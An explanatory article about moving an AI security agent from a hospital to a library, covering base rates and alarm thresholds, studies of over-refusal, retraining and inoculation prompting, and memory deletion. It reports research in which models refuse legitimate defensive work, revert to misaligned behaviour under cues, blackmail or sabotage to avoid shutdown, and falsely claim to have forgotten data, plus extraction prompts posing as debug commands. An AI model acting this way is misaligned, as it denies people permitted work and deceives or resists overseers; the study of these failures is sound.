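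Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it gave a false alarm for one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that Axelsson's point still holds.

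An agent's notes can contain a base rate without stating it. The note "Night logins from unknown machines are often intruders" was true at the hospital, but it combines what attacks look like with how common they are, and the second part is wrong for the library. When targets became rare, detection dogs began searching less within days, but a model with frozen weights will adjust only if its context reflects the change.

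### How much evidence justifies acting

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among hostile events than among harmless ones. For the alarm in the example, it is 0.95/0.05 = 19 when the alarm sounds and 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 when it stays silent. Signal detection theory, which studies how to pick out signals from noise, gives the best threshold for acting:

act when likelihood ratio > (P(benign) / P(hostile)) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

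*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The penalty for each wrong decision includes the benefit that the right one would have brought.

Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm at the hospital, where it could close a ward, and ten times as much at the library. The hospital's threshold is then (0.8/0.2) × (1/100) = 0.04, and the library's is (0.999/0.001) × (1/10), or about 100. An alarm at the library therefore requires evidence about 2,500 times as strong. The rarity of attacks there accounts for a factor of about 250, and the lesser harm of a miss accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

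| | Hospital | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile events | 20% | 0.1% |
| Alarms that are right | 83% | 2% |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to act | 0.04 | 100 |
| Probability of an attack needed to act | 1% | 9% |

With these numbers, the hospital should act even when the alarm is silent, because silence has a ratio of 0.053, which is above the threshold of 0.04. About 100 of every 7,700 events with no alarm are attacks, and each missed attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms. Such a low threshold is realistic only for an action that does little harm when it is unnecessary, such as asking for a second proof of identity. At the library, the alarm's ratio of 19 is well below the threshold of 100, so the agent should not act on the alarm alone. The best policy with the same alarm is therefore to act on every event at the hospital and on none at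 the library.

Most evidence is a matter of degree. Six failed logins from a borrowed phone might be three times as common among attacks as among harmless events. That ratio is far above the hospital's threshold and far below the library's. An agent that locked the library reader's account would be applying the rule that had worked best at the hospital.

A human security officer who moved to the library might make the same mistake. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) report in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the costs and benefits in an experiment.

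### Correcting an old judgement

If only the base rate has changed, the library can correct the agent's ratings without retraining it:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before anyone looks at the evidence. An event that the agent rates 90% likely to be hostile has odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 at the hospital and are about 0.001 at the library, so the same event at the library has odds of 9 × 0.001/0.25 = 0.036, or a probability of about 3.5%.

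Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula and also showed how likely an attack must be before acting on it is justified. If correct decisions do no harm, this threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. The threshold is 1/101 (about 1%) at the hospital and 1/11 (about 9%) at the library. The corrected 3.5% is below the library's threshold. The agent would have to rate an event at least 96% likely to be hostile, by its old standards, before locking an account there.

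The correction can work very well when its assumptions hold. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), a program's well-calibrated probabilities became misleading after the base rates changed, and correcting for the change made them almost perfectly calibrated again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains that the same method works in the other direction, when a disease becomes more common, as in an outbreak.

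The numbers are hard to get for an agent. Many agents act without giving a probability that anyone could correct. When a program does give probabilities, they are often overconfident and need calibrating first, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which estimates new base rates from the cases a program sees after deployment. Rare attacks also take a long time to count. If one event in 1,000 is hostile, the library has a 37% chance of seeing no attacks in its first 1,000 events, so it might do better to start with figures from similar libraries.

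### When harmless events look different

Elkan's formula assumes that attacks look the same in both places and that harmless events do too. The second assumption probably fails at the library. Hospital staff mostly log in from known machines at the start of a shift, while library readers borrow phones, share public computers and forget passwords they use twice a year. If the alarm sounded for 15% of harmless events at the library instead of 5%, its likelihood ratio would fall from 19 to about 6, and only about 0.6% of alarms would be right. Attacks may also differ, since a criminal who wants library accounts may use methods no one used against the hospital.

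Words can lose their value as evidence in the same way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests to language models from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, and stating that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. Such words may be some evidence of bad intent among the general public, but they are evidence of almost nothing among people whose job is to stop attacks. Correcting for the base rate would not reveal this, so the library would have to look at a sample of its own harmless events.

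### Models trained to expect attacks

Training against attacks can also teach a model to react to cues that are not good evidence of an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a model to resist prompt injection. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. The original Mistral model failed to answer the second question 2.3% of the time. That rate rose to 62.2% after StruQ and 89.6% after SecAlign, though both trained versions still almost always answered the first question.

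Li and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, in which the malicious instruction usually came late in the prompt. A model could do well in training by distrusting whatever came last, without learning what makes an instruction malicious. Some of the increase in refusals may reflect lost ability rather than suspicion, because the count includes garbled or unfinished answers. Still, the hospital's logs could contain a similar shortcut. If nearly every login from outside the building was an attack, an agent trained on those logs might learn only to distrust outside logins, which is how most library readers connect.

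Suspicious words had a less consistent effect. When harmless prompts contained three words common in attacks, the Mistral model trained with StruQ wrongly classified 15.0% of them as attacks, compared with 2.7% for the original model. The version trained with SecAlign misclassified none. Some filters that screen prompts before they reach a model did much worse. One, ProtectAIv2, flagged 53.9% of these prompts and still flagged 23.8% after Li and colleagues removed the words.

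Rules that a system learns from past failures can cause similar problems without any change to the weights. *SkillShield* (2026) compared security rules written in advance with rules drawn from records of earlier failures, testing six models on 731 harmless programming tasks. In the worst case, a model refused 16.3% of the tasks under rules drawn from failures, compared with 0.27% under rules written in advance. The rules written in advance usually named specific dangerous commands, while those drawn from failures relied on broader signs that harmless tasks can share. The average refusal rate was at most 1.49% for any type of rule, so learning from failures does not always cause this many refusals.

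Recent general-purpose models have become much better at recognising harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of this ability. On FalseReject, a newer and harder test, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. On a third test, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. If a filter like this were blocking harmless requests to a library's agent, retraining the model would not stop it.

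*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took the harmless elements of dangerous requests that set off refusals and built innocent examples around them. Training on these examples led to fewer unnecessary refusals than training on ordinary instructions. It also required fewer examples and did not make the models less safe. This suggests training the library's agent on examples of readers who forget passwords and log in at night, since examples about printers would not teach it which suspicious-looking logins are harmless.

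Developers can also design defences that disturb less of a model's ordinary behaviour. In *RAISED* (2026), two standard kinds of defensive training noticeably changed a model's responses to 500 harmless questions, while training the model on its own responses (self-distillation) changed them much less. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that removes malicious instructions from a text and passes on the rest. Agents using it completed nearly as many harmless tasks as agents with no defence, whereas some attack detectors stopped agents from doing legitimate work.

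These experiments show that defensive training can cause misplaced suspicion, but we can't use them to predict how suspicious the hospital's agent would be, because none of them exposed a model to months of real attacks.

### Whether a wary agent is worth its false alarms

Being wary can be rational even when most alarms are false. Library staff might reasonably prefer to annoy a few readers rather than let in one criminal. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss would be so great if it were fraudulent.

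The library's alarm raises about 53 false alarms for every attack it catches, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than 53 false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the wary agent does more harm than good. If it does as much harm as 100, as at the hospital, the library should act on every alarm even though 98% are false. A miss might do that much harm at a library whose accounts gave access to payment details or to the city's network.

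The right threshold also depends on what the agent does when the alarm sounds. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can set several thresholds, each for a different action. Suppose sending a reader a confirmation code stops an attacker as well as a lockout does, but an unnecessary code does only a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful lockout. A miss then does as much harm as 1,000 unnecessary codes, and the likelihood ratio needed to justify a code falls to about 1. Six failed logins, with a likelihood ratio of three, would justify a code but not a lockout.

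*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for more signals as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Two independent alarms would have a combined likelihood ratio of 19 × 19 = 361, enough for the library to lock an account. But repeated failed logins are often not independent. A reader who has forgotten her password will fail the seventh time for the same reason as the sixth, so further failures add little evidence that she is an attacker.

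Making an agent more suspicious does not always make it safer. For any one detector, a lower threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that very cautious defences for language models often refused safe requests, though the rate depended on both the defence and the model. But some systems are better than others at telling attacks from harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 older open models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of toxic ones, while another had rates of 0.8% and 0.16%. The library should therefore check that its agent's suspicion catches attackers before accepting the false alarms it causes.

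*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit an agent's caution by planting text that makes it refuse legitimate work. False alarms also wear out the people who handle them. Axelsson cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators lose faith in a warning system well before half of its alarms are false. If the library required a librarian to approve every lockout and 98% of the requests were mistaken, she would probably soon start approving or rejecting them without looking.

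## What retraining an AI agent removes and what it hides

If the hospital fine-tuned its agent on its own logs, the agent's suspicion of failed logins may be in its weights, and new notes and instructions may not fully overcome it. The library, or whoever runs the model for it, could then train the agent further. Experiments from 2026 show that such training can almost eliminate unwanted behaviour in ordinary tests but leave some of it when prompts resemble the old training.

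### Four ways to retrain

The simplest method is to fine-tune the agent on ordinary work. The library collects typical requests, has a librarian or a well-behaved model write good responses, and trains the agent on the pairs. This doesn't require the hospital's logs.

A developer can also go back to the model as it was before the hospital fine-tuned it, then train it on hospital alerts and help desk requests together. The agent keeps practicing its security skills while it learns the new job, but the hospital examples still teach it to lock accounts.

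Training on reasons and principles adds explanations to the examples. In one example, the agent might leave a reader's account open after failed logins and explain that at a library these mostly come from forgotten passwords. Some training texts are documents or stories about how the agent should behave and why, and contain no requests.

Inoculation prompting has to happen during the original training, so the library cannot use it on an agent that the hospital has already trained. The hospital would put an instruction in front of every training example, such as "You are defending a hospital under attack, so lock suspicious accounts at once", and remove it after training. Because the instruction already makes lockouts likely, training does much less to change how the agent behaves without it. Ideally, the agent learns to lock accounts only as an exception.

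### Good conduct after bad, or mixed with it

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested all of these methods except training on principles. They took GPT-4o trained on insecure code, as in the earlier experiment, and trained it further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked it the usual eight general questions, with and without a system prompt telling it to format its answer as text in the programming language Python. This format resembled the insecure-code training, though the questions had nothing to do with code.

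After training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue. With the cue, it gave them about ten times as often (0.41%), while the original GPT-4o gave none. That rate is only about ten bad answers in 2,400, from three trained models answering eight questions 100 times each. But Dubiński and colleagues repeated the finding with another set of good examples and with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, so it does not depend on one model or dataset.

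Mixing insecure code with good conversation left far more misalignment behind than training on them in sequence. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the same cue produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in GPT-4o, more than 50 times the rate after training in sequence, and 31.2% of the time in GPT-4.1. Without the cue, both models looked well behaved. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, their rates of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively.

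The odds of a misaligned answer show how the two methods differ.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue | Cue multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | about 7 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% | about 10 |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with good examples | under 0.4% | 22.3% | more than 70 |

Later training on good examples made bad answers rarer everywhere but left the cue about as influential as before, while mixing good and bad examples made the cue much more influential. This comparison is rough, because the 65% comes from an earlier experiment with similar cues and the rates near zero rest on very few answers. But it fits Dubiński and colleagues' proposed explanation that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. In a mixed set, the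 format of a request reliably indicates whether the response is good or bad, so a model can fit all the examples by relying on the format.

Even a mix with 5% insecure code left some misalignment that the cue could bring out. So a few bad decisions in the hospital's logs could leave the agent with a habit that appears when it sees a similar alert, even if they don't corrupt its behavior in general.

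The subject of a request can also act as a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and none to one about a road trip. If a library reader asks for help with a hospital appointment form, the agent might likewise behave as it did at the hospital.

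Retraining an agent that uses tools only on conversations may leave much more of its old behavior in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat in training and had become more broadly misaligned. After safety training on chats, the models no longer showed the misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they acted as agents. The library's agent will change accounts as well as talk to readers, so its training should include both.

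### Behaviour learned as an exception

Dubiński and colleagues also retested models trained on insecure code that users had asked for, which had earlier seemed free of broad misalignment. When the general questions were presented as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but it almost never did in the standard test. A model trained on secure code almost never gave them in either case. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time when the questions were presented as class material. So if the hospital's training examples included its reasons for locking accounts, the habit might spread less but return when a prompt at the library gives similar reasons.

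Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. This kept misaligned answers down when they removed the prompt, but the model still gave them under innocent prompts, such as one describing it as "a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

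Some prompts brought back the trained behaviour even though they meant the opposite of the training prompt. One dataset included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, models trained on it called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses when a question used the same format as those examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, seven of them claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, but with it, the successfully inoculated models did so almost every time. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others.

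The library should therefore be careful with an instruction like "You are no longer defending a hospital from attackers", because it might bring out the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Describing the new job without mentioning the old one may be safer. The risk varies, though. When a different inoculation prompt was used, about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona disappeared in every model and returned only under very similar prompts.

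It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will act as a cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activity that different prompts produced inside a model just before it responded. Prompts whose activity was closer to that of the inoculation prompt revived more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted their effect better than similarity between the texts did. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model would have to test prompts one by one.

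Two changes to the original training reduced the problem. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 3.1% of the time if its training examples included the reasoning behind each response, and 6.3% if the researchers had removed it. The reasoning may help because it includes an innocent purpose, namely that the user wants a wrong answer.

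Inoculation prompting can be useful despite these failures. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The models in those experiments learned from their own responses and reasoned before answering, which may explain part of the difference from the failures above. The tests also left out the inoculation prompt.

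Training with a fixed prompt can also confine useful behaviour to the old setting. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes models that learned two traits at once, such as answering in French and being playful. When researchers trained the models with a prompt that asked only for playfulness and then removed it, both traits were suppressed. In some experiments, an irrelevant prompt had the same effect. Using thousands of rewordings instead of one fixed prompt usually restored the wanted trait, but often restored the unwanted one too.

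An agent trained under one unchanging hospital prompt might therefore seem less suspicious and less skilled as soon as the library replaces that prompt. If the library also retrains the model that week, it cannot tell which change made the agent calmer, so it should test the retrained agent under the old prompt too.

### How far this resembles renewal in animals

When an old cue brings back a trained habit, the effect resembles renewal. Bouton's rats relapsed most strongly in the chamber where they had first learned to press the lever. Dubiński and colleagues' models also did worst when a prompt recalled the original training. In both cases, a test that resembles the retraining makes it look more effective than it was.

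But the rats also pressed again in a chamber new to them, whereas the retrained GPT-4o answered most general questions well unless they came with a cue. In animals, the old response seems to return wherever the newer lesson does not clearly apply, while in the retrained model it returned mainly where the older lesson applied. Models trained with inoculation prompts fall in between, since prompts with little connection to the training could also trigger the old response.

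Fine-tuning also works differently from extinction, which appears to leave what an animal first learned intact. Fine-tuning directly adjusts the weights that produced the bad answers, so it can weaken the old behaviour itself. The fall from about 65% to 0.41% with coding cues suggests that it did, though we can't tell from low rates alone whether training erased the behaviour or only suppressed it.

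A model has no equivalent of spontaneous recovery, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again, and the same prompt a year later gives the same probabilities. But the prompts may change. If the library buys security software in its second year and the alerts look like the hospital's, an old habit could appear for the first time since the handover.

### Teaching reasons

The effects of retraining can also spread well beyond its examples, and how far they spread depends strongly on what the examples contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned the model on several datasets, whose size they counted in tokens (words or parts of words), and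 measured how often it still did these things.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Bad actions in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these dilemmas with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

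Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action in very similar situations had surprisingly little effect. Examples that gave good reasons for the action worked much better. The most efficient examples were those in which the model advised a person who faced the dilemma, even though they were the least like the test. The quality of the advice depended on Claude rewriting each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad actions was 19%.

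The advice also improved the model's overall behaviour in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test could improve a model's test results without improving its results in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

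Training on texts about principles also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values when they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

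For the library, this suggests training the agent on examples in which it explains why it sends a confirmation code instead of locking an account, and others in which it advises a librarian on the same question. But Kutasov and colleagues were solving a somewhat different problem. They believe the bad behaviour came mainly from a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The hospital's agent would have a habit learned in training, and changing a habit may be harder than filling a gap. The tests also covered a limited set of situations and mostly mid-sized and small Claude models, and the researchers do not fully understand why their methods work.

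Other evidence on whether retraining generalises is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

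Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, as Kutasov does, is giving a general judgement about the company's experience, not the result of one experiment. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt generalised poorly and only lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. They found what worked by trying many datasets and checking the results with a test they trusted. A library that trained its agent once on a few thousand polite help desk conversations would have little reason to expect the same success.

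### Ordinary tasks with hospital cues

The most direct way to weaken a cue is to train the agent to behave well when the cue is present. *ContextLift* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned on harmful data about security, law or medicine. Without protection, 34% to 38% of their answers were misaligned even when the prompt contained no cue. Mixing in general examples of safe behaviour lowered the rate to 1.9% to 5.6%, but one sentence mentioning the subject of the harmful data brought much of the misalignment back.

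The researchers then replaced half of the safe examples with copies of the other half, placed in contexts taken from the harmful data. For comparison, they also placed copies in contexts from everyday chats.

| Safe examples in the mix | Security cue | Legal cue | Medical cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| With copies in everyday contexts | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
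| With copies in contexts from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Copies with no added context did not help, so the gain came from the contexts. Even the best mixture left 12.8% of answers misaligned under the medical cue. The researchers also added the safe examples during the harmful training, whereas the library would retrain an agent afterwards. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, much less misalignment remained when the good examples came later, so the library might start from a better position. But nobody has tested the two approaches together on an agent like this one.

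*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a way to produce such examples without writing new responses. The model answers a request without the old cue. Then the researchers add the cue to the request and train the model to give the same answer. The library could do this with any request that its agent already handles well in the library's own format.

The library's training set could combine several kinds of task:

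- ordinary requests, such as booking a room, in the library's own format
- the same requests under the hospital's old system prompt, or with hospital words in them
- forgotten passwords and late-night logins in the layout of the hospital's alerts, with responses that explain why a confirmation code is enough
- real attacks in both the hospital's format and the library's, with responses that stop them.

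The attacks are necessary because an agent that saw only harmless events in the hospital's layout could learn to ignore anything in that layout. Many of the tasks should require tool use, because good conduct in conversation may not carry over to actions. Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training generalised better when chat examples had more varied system prompts and included descriptions of tools, even though the tools weren't needed.

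To make these examples, the library needs the hospital's system prompt and the layout of its alerts, but not the names of patients or staff. The hospital could supply both at the handover, with invented details in place of real ones. If it refuses, the library can still vary the contexts in its own examples, since everyday contexts removed more than half of the cued misalignment in *ContextLift*. But when it tests the agent, it would have to guess which cues matter, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that people who have not seen the original training data are unlikely to guess them.

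## What resetting removes, loses and leaves behind

If the library doubts that retraining will last, it can reset part of the agent instead. The five common resets range from closing a conversation to reloading the model's weights, and some are possible only if somebody saved the necessary data months earlier.

| Reset | What it removes | What must exist beforehand | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
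| New session | The conversation so far, with its plans and working summaries | Nothing, but unsaved work disappears | Notes, permissions, weights |
| Deleting memory | Notes and transcripts | A copy of anything worth keeping | Backups, other agents' copies, weights |
| Withdrawing permissions | The power to take an action, or to take it without approval | A list of what the agent may do | The habit itself, and changes already made |
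| Removing an adapter | Everything the adapter's training taught | An adapter still separate from the base model | Notes, and the base model's own training |
| Restoring saved weights | All training since the copy was made | A copy from before the unwanted training | Notes, and any earlier training |

### Starting a new session

A new session clears the model's context, including last night's alerts. The other resets depend on this step, because a running agent keeps using text it has already read. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes tests on agents that had built up summaries, unfinished plans and a cache of the model's earlier calculations. Deleting an item from memory while the agent kept running did not reduce leakage at all. Telling the agent to forget the item also failed once the researchers probed for it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found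 that models claim to have forgotten things they can still repeat, so an agent's own report of forgetting is not reliable evidence.

An agent can lose one item without a full restart by returning to its state just before it read the item and redoing everything after that. If the item arrived at step τ of T, removing every trace of it takes at least T − τ + 1 repeated steps. That is only a few steps if the agent read the item an hour ago, but the hospital's agent picked up its habits in the first weeks, so it would have to repeat nearly all of its 18 months.

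### Deleting memory

An agent can store one fact in many places. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent her new door code. That evening the agent summarizes the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. Deleting her message leaves the code in the summary and the profile, and perhaps in the search index and a backup.

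Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much an agent's memory gives away, before and after deletion. They hid random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories, then tried to get the agent to repeat them. Some prompts asked outright, some asked what the agent remembered about the user, and some posed as a developer's debugging command. Three measures came out of this:

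- Recall is the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answers correctly.
- Leakage is the share of hidden strings that the agent repeats exactly.
- Residue is the leakage that remains after deletion, measured separately for original records and summaries.

With Google's Gemma 3 12B and raw transcripts in memory, recall was 57% and leakage was 73%. When the memory held only summaries of key facts from each session, recall fell slightly to 52% and leakage fell to 29%. But the summaries made deletion harder. In a smaller test on 50 histories, deleting only the original records left about 20% of the strings recoverable from the summaries, which was no better than deleting nothing. Rewriting the affected summaries, deleting them or redacting the string each reduced that share to zero.

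These tests looked only for exact strings, so they would have missed a paraphrased secret. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied secrets that can be inferred from other records. For example, a contract may name a firm, a filing may name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking may name the owner's spouse. Together these records link the spouse to the contract, though no single one does. The researchers wrote 456 such secrets into long conversations, then deleted every message that stated them. Models that read the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. The agents' own searches missed much of that evidence, so the agents appeared to have forgotten more than they had.

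After a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough to hide any one of them. Real deletions may work better, because these conversations were designed so that each secret could be inferred, and the readers received all the relevant evidence at once. Still, a hospital that deletes every agent note containing a patient's name can't assume that the patient's story is gone.

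Someone who steals the storage can recover even more. Ameur and colleagues gave a simulated attacker every file and every current encryption key, and the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. The popular memory program mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In the researchers' own system, each note's encryption key depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Destroying one message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, wherever the copies are. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets from this system.

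The system also destroys innocent notes. If a model wrote a note after seeing f messages, and users later delete a random share p of all messages, the note survives with probability

P(note survives) ≈ (1 − p)^f

A note based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving the deletion of 1% of messages, compared with 96% for a note based on four. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of notes when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. The agent can write new notes from the remaining messages, but this takes more calls to the model. A hospital that expects to hand over its agent would benefit from having it write notes that each cover only a few messages from the start.

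### The hospital's secrets

Even if the agent treated every library reader perfectly, some of its memory would have to be deleted. Its notes may name patients, record which staff work alone at night and list unpatched machines. The people who extracted strings in Chen and colleagues' experiment had no access to the files and could only talk to the agent, as anyone can at a library help desk. The library also has no use for patients' data, and patients may have a legal right to have it erased.

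The hospital should do this before the handover, because afterwards the library will already have the data. Starting with an empty store and copying in only approved notes is safer than removing secrets from the old one, where any secret a reviewer misses will remain. If the hospital fine-tuned the agent on its logs, some secrets may also be in the weights, and clearing the store won't remove them.

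### Withdrawing permissions and undoing changes

Withdrawing a permission works regardless of the agent's habits, but it affects only future actions. Suppose that after a bad first month, the library withdraws the agent's permission to lock accounts. Accounts the agent locked stay locked, addresses it blocked stay blocked, and a script it scheduled to run every night keeps running. Any access key it created for another program may also keep working. To undo these changes, the library needs a log of them, and a log the agent wrote itself may be incomplete.

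Data in connected services has to be cleared separately from an agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which requires separate steps to delete saved memories, past chats, files and data in connected apps. Someone who deletes only the saved memories could easily believe they had deleted everything.

Notes that the agent passed to other agents are even harder to remove. If the hospital's agent sent a list of suspicious addresses to an agent at a nearby clinic, the clinic has its own copy and perhaps its own summaries of it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between text that can still be read, influence on later decisions, and material that could be used to reconstruct what was deleted. Deleting the original record removes only the readable text in one place. The survey found no demonstration of complete removal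 across agents with different owners, or of protection when an old copy reconnects later.

Deleted information can also return through the agent's own work. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether an agent reconstructs deleted information from what remains, writes it back into memory and recalls it in a later session. If a library clears the agent's notes but leaves its old reports in a shared folder, the agent could restore the deleted information this way without anyone noticing.

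### Removing an adapter or restoring saved weights

An adapter allows an exact reset. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes one that takes the model's internal activity h at some layer and passes on

a = Uh

Training changes only U, which starts as the identity matrix, so it has no effect at first. The rest of the model stays fixed, and removing the adapter restores the original calculation. If the hospital trained its agent this way, the library can recover the model as it was before that training, unless someone has merged the adapter into the main weights. But developers sometimes store a correction in an adapter, such as training that makes a model forget a dangerous fact, and removing that adapter brings the fact back.

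If the hospital's training wasn't stored in a separate adapter, resetting the agent requires a copy of the weights from before that training. With a hosted model, the developer usually decides whether to keep that copy, and it may have retired the old version. Removing an adapter or restoring old weights erases good lessons along with bad ones. An agent that learned from the same logs to recognise fraudulent email and to distrust outsiders loses both.

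Neither reset changes the agent's notes, and these can partly undo the reset. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that five of six models trained to forget certain facts scored higher on questions about those facts when they had access to an agent's memory. A restored model may likewise pick up old habits from its fine-tuned predecessor's notes, as models did when they inherited each other's histories.

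### Unlearning

If no earlier copy of the weights exists, a developer can try unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The simplest method runs ordinary training in reverse and lowers the probability of the texts the model should forget. It adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = average of log π_θ(x) over the texts x to be forgotten

Another method, called RMU, scrambles the internal activity that those texts produce by pushing it in a random direction.

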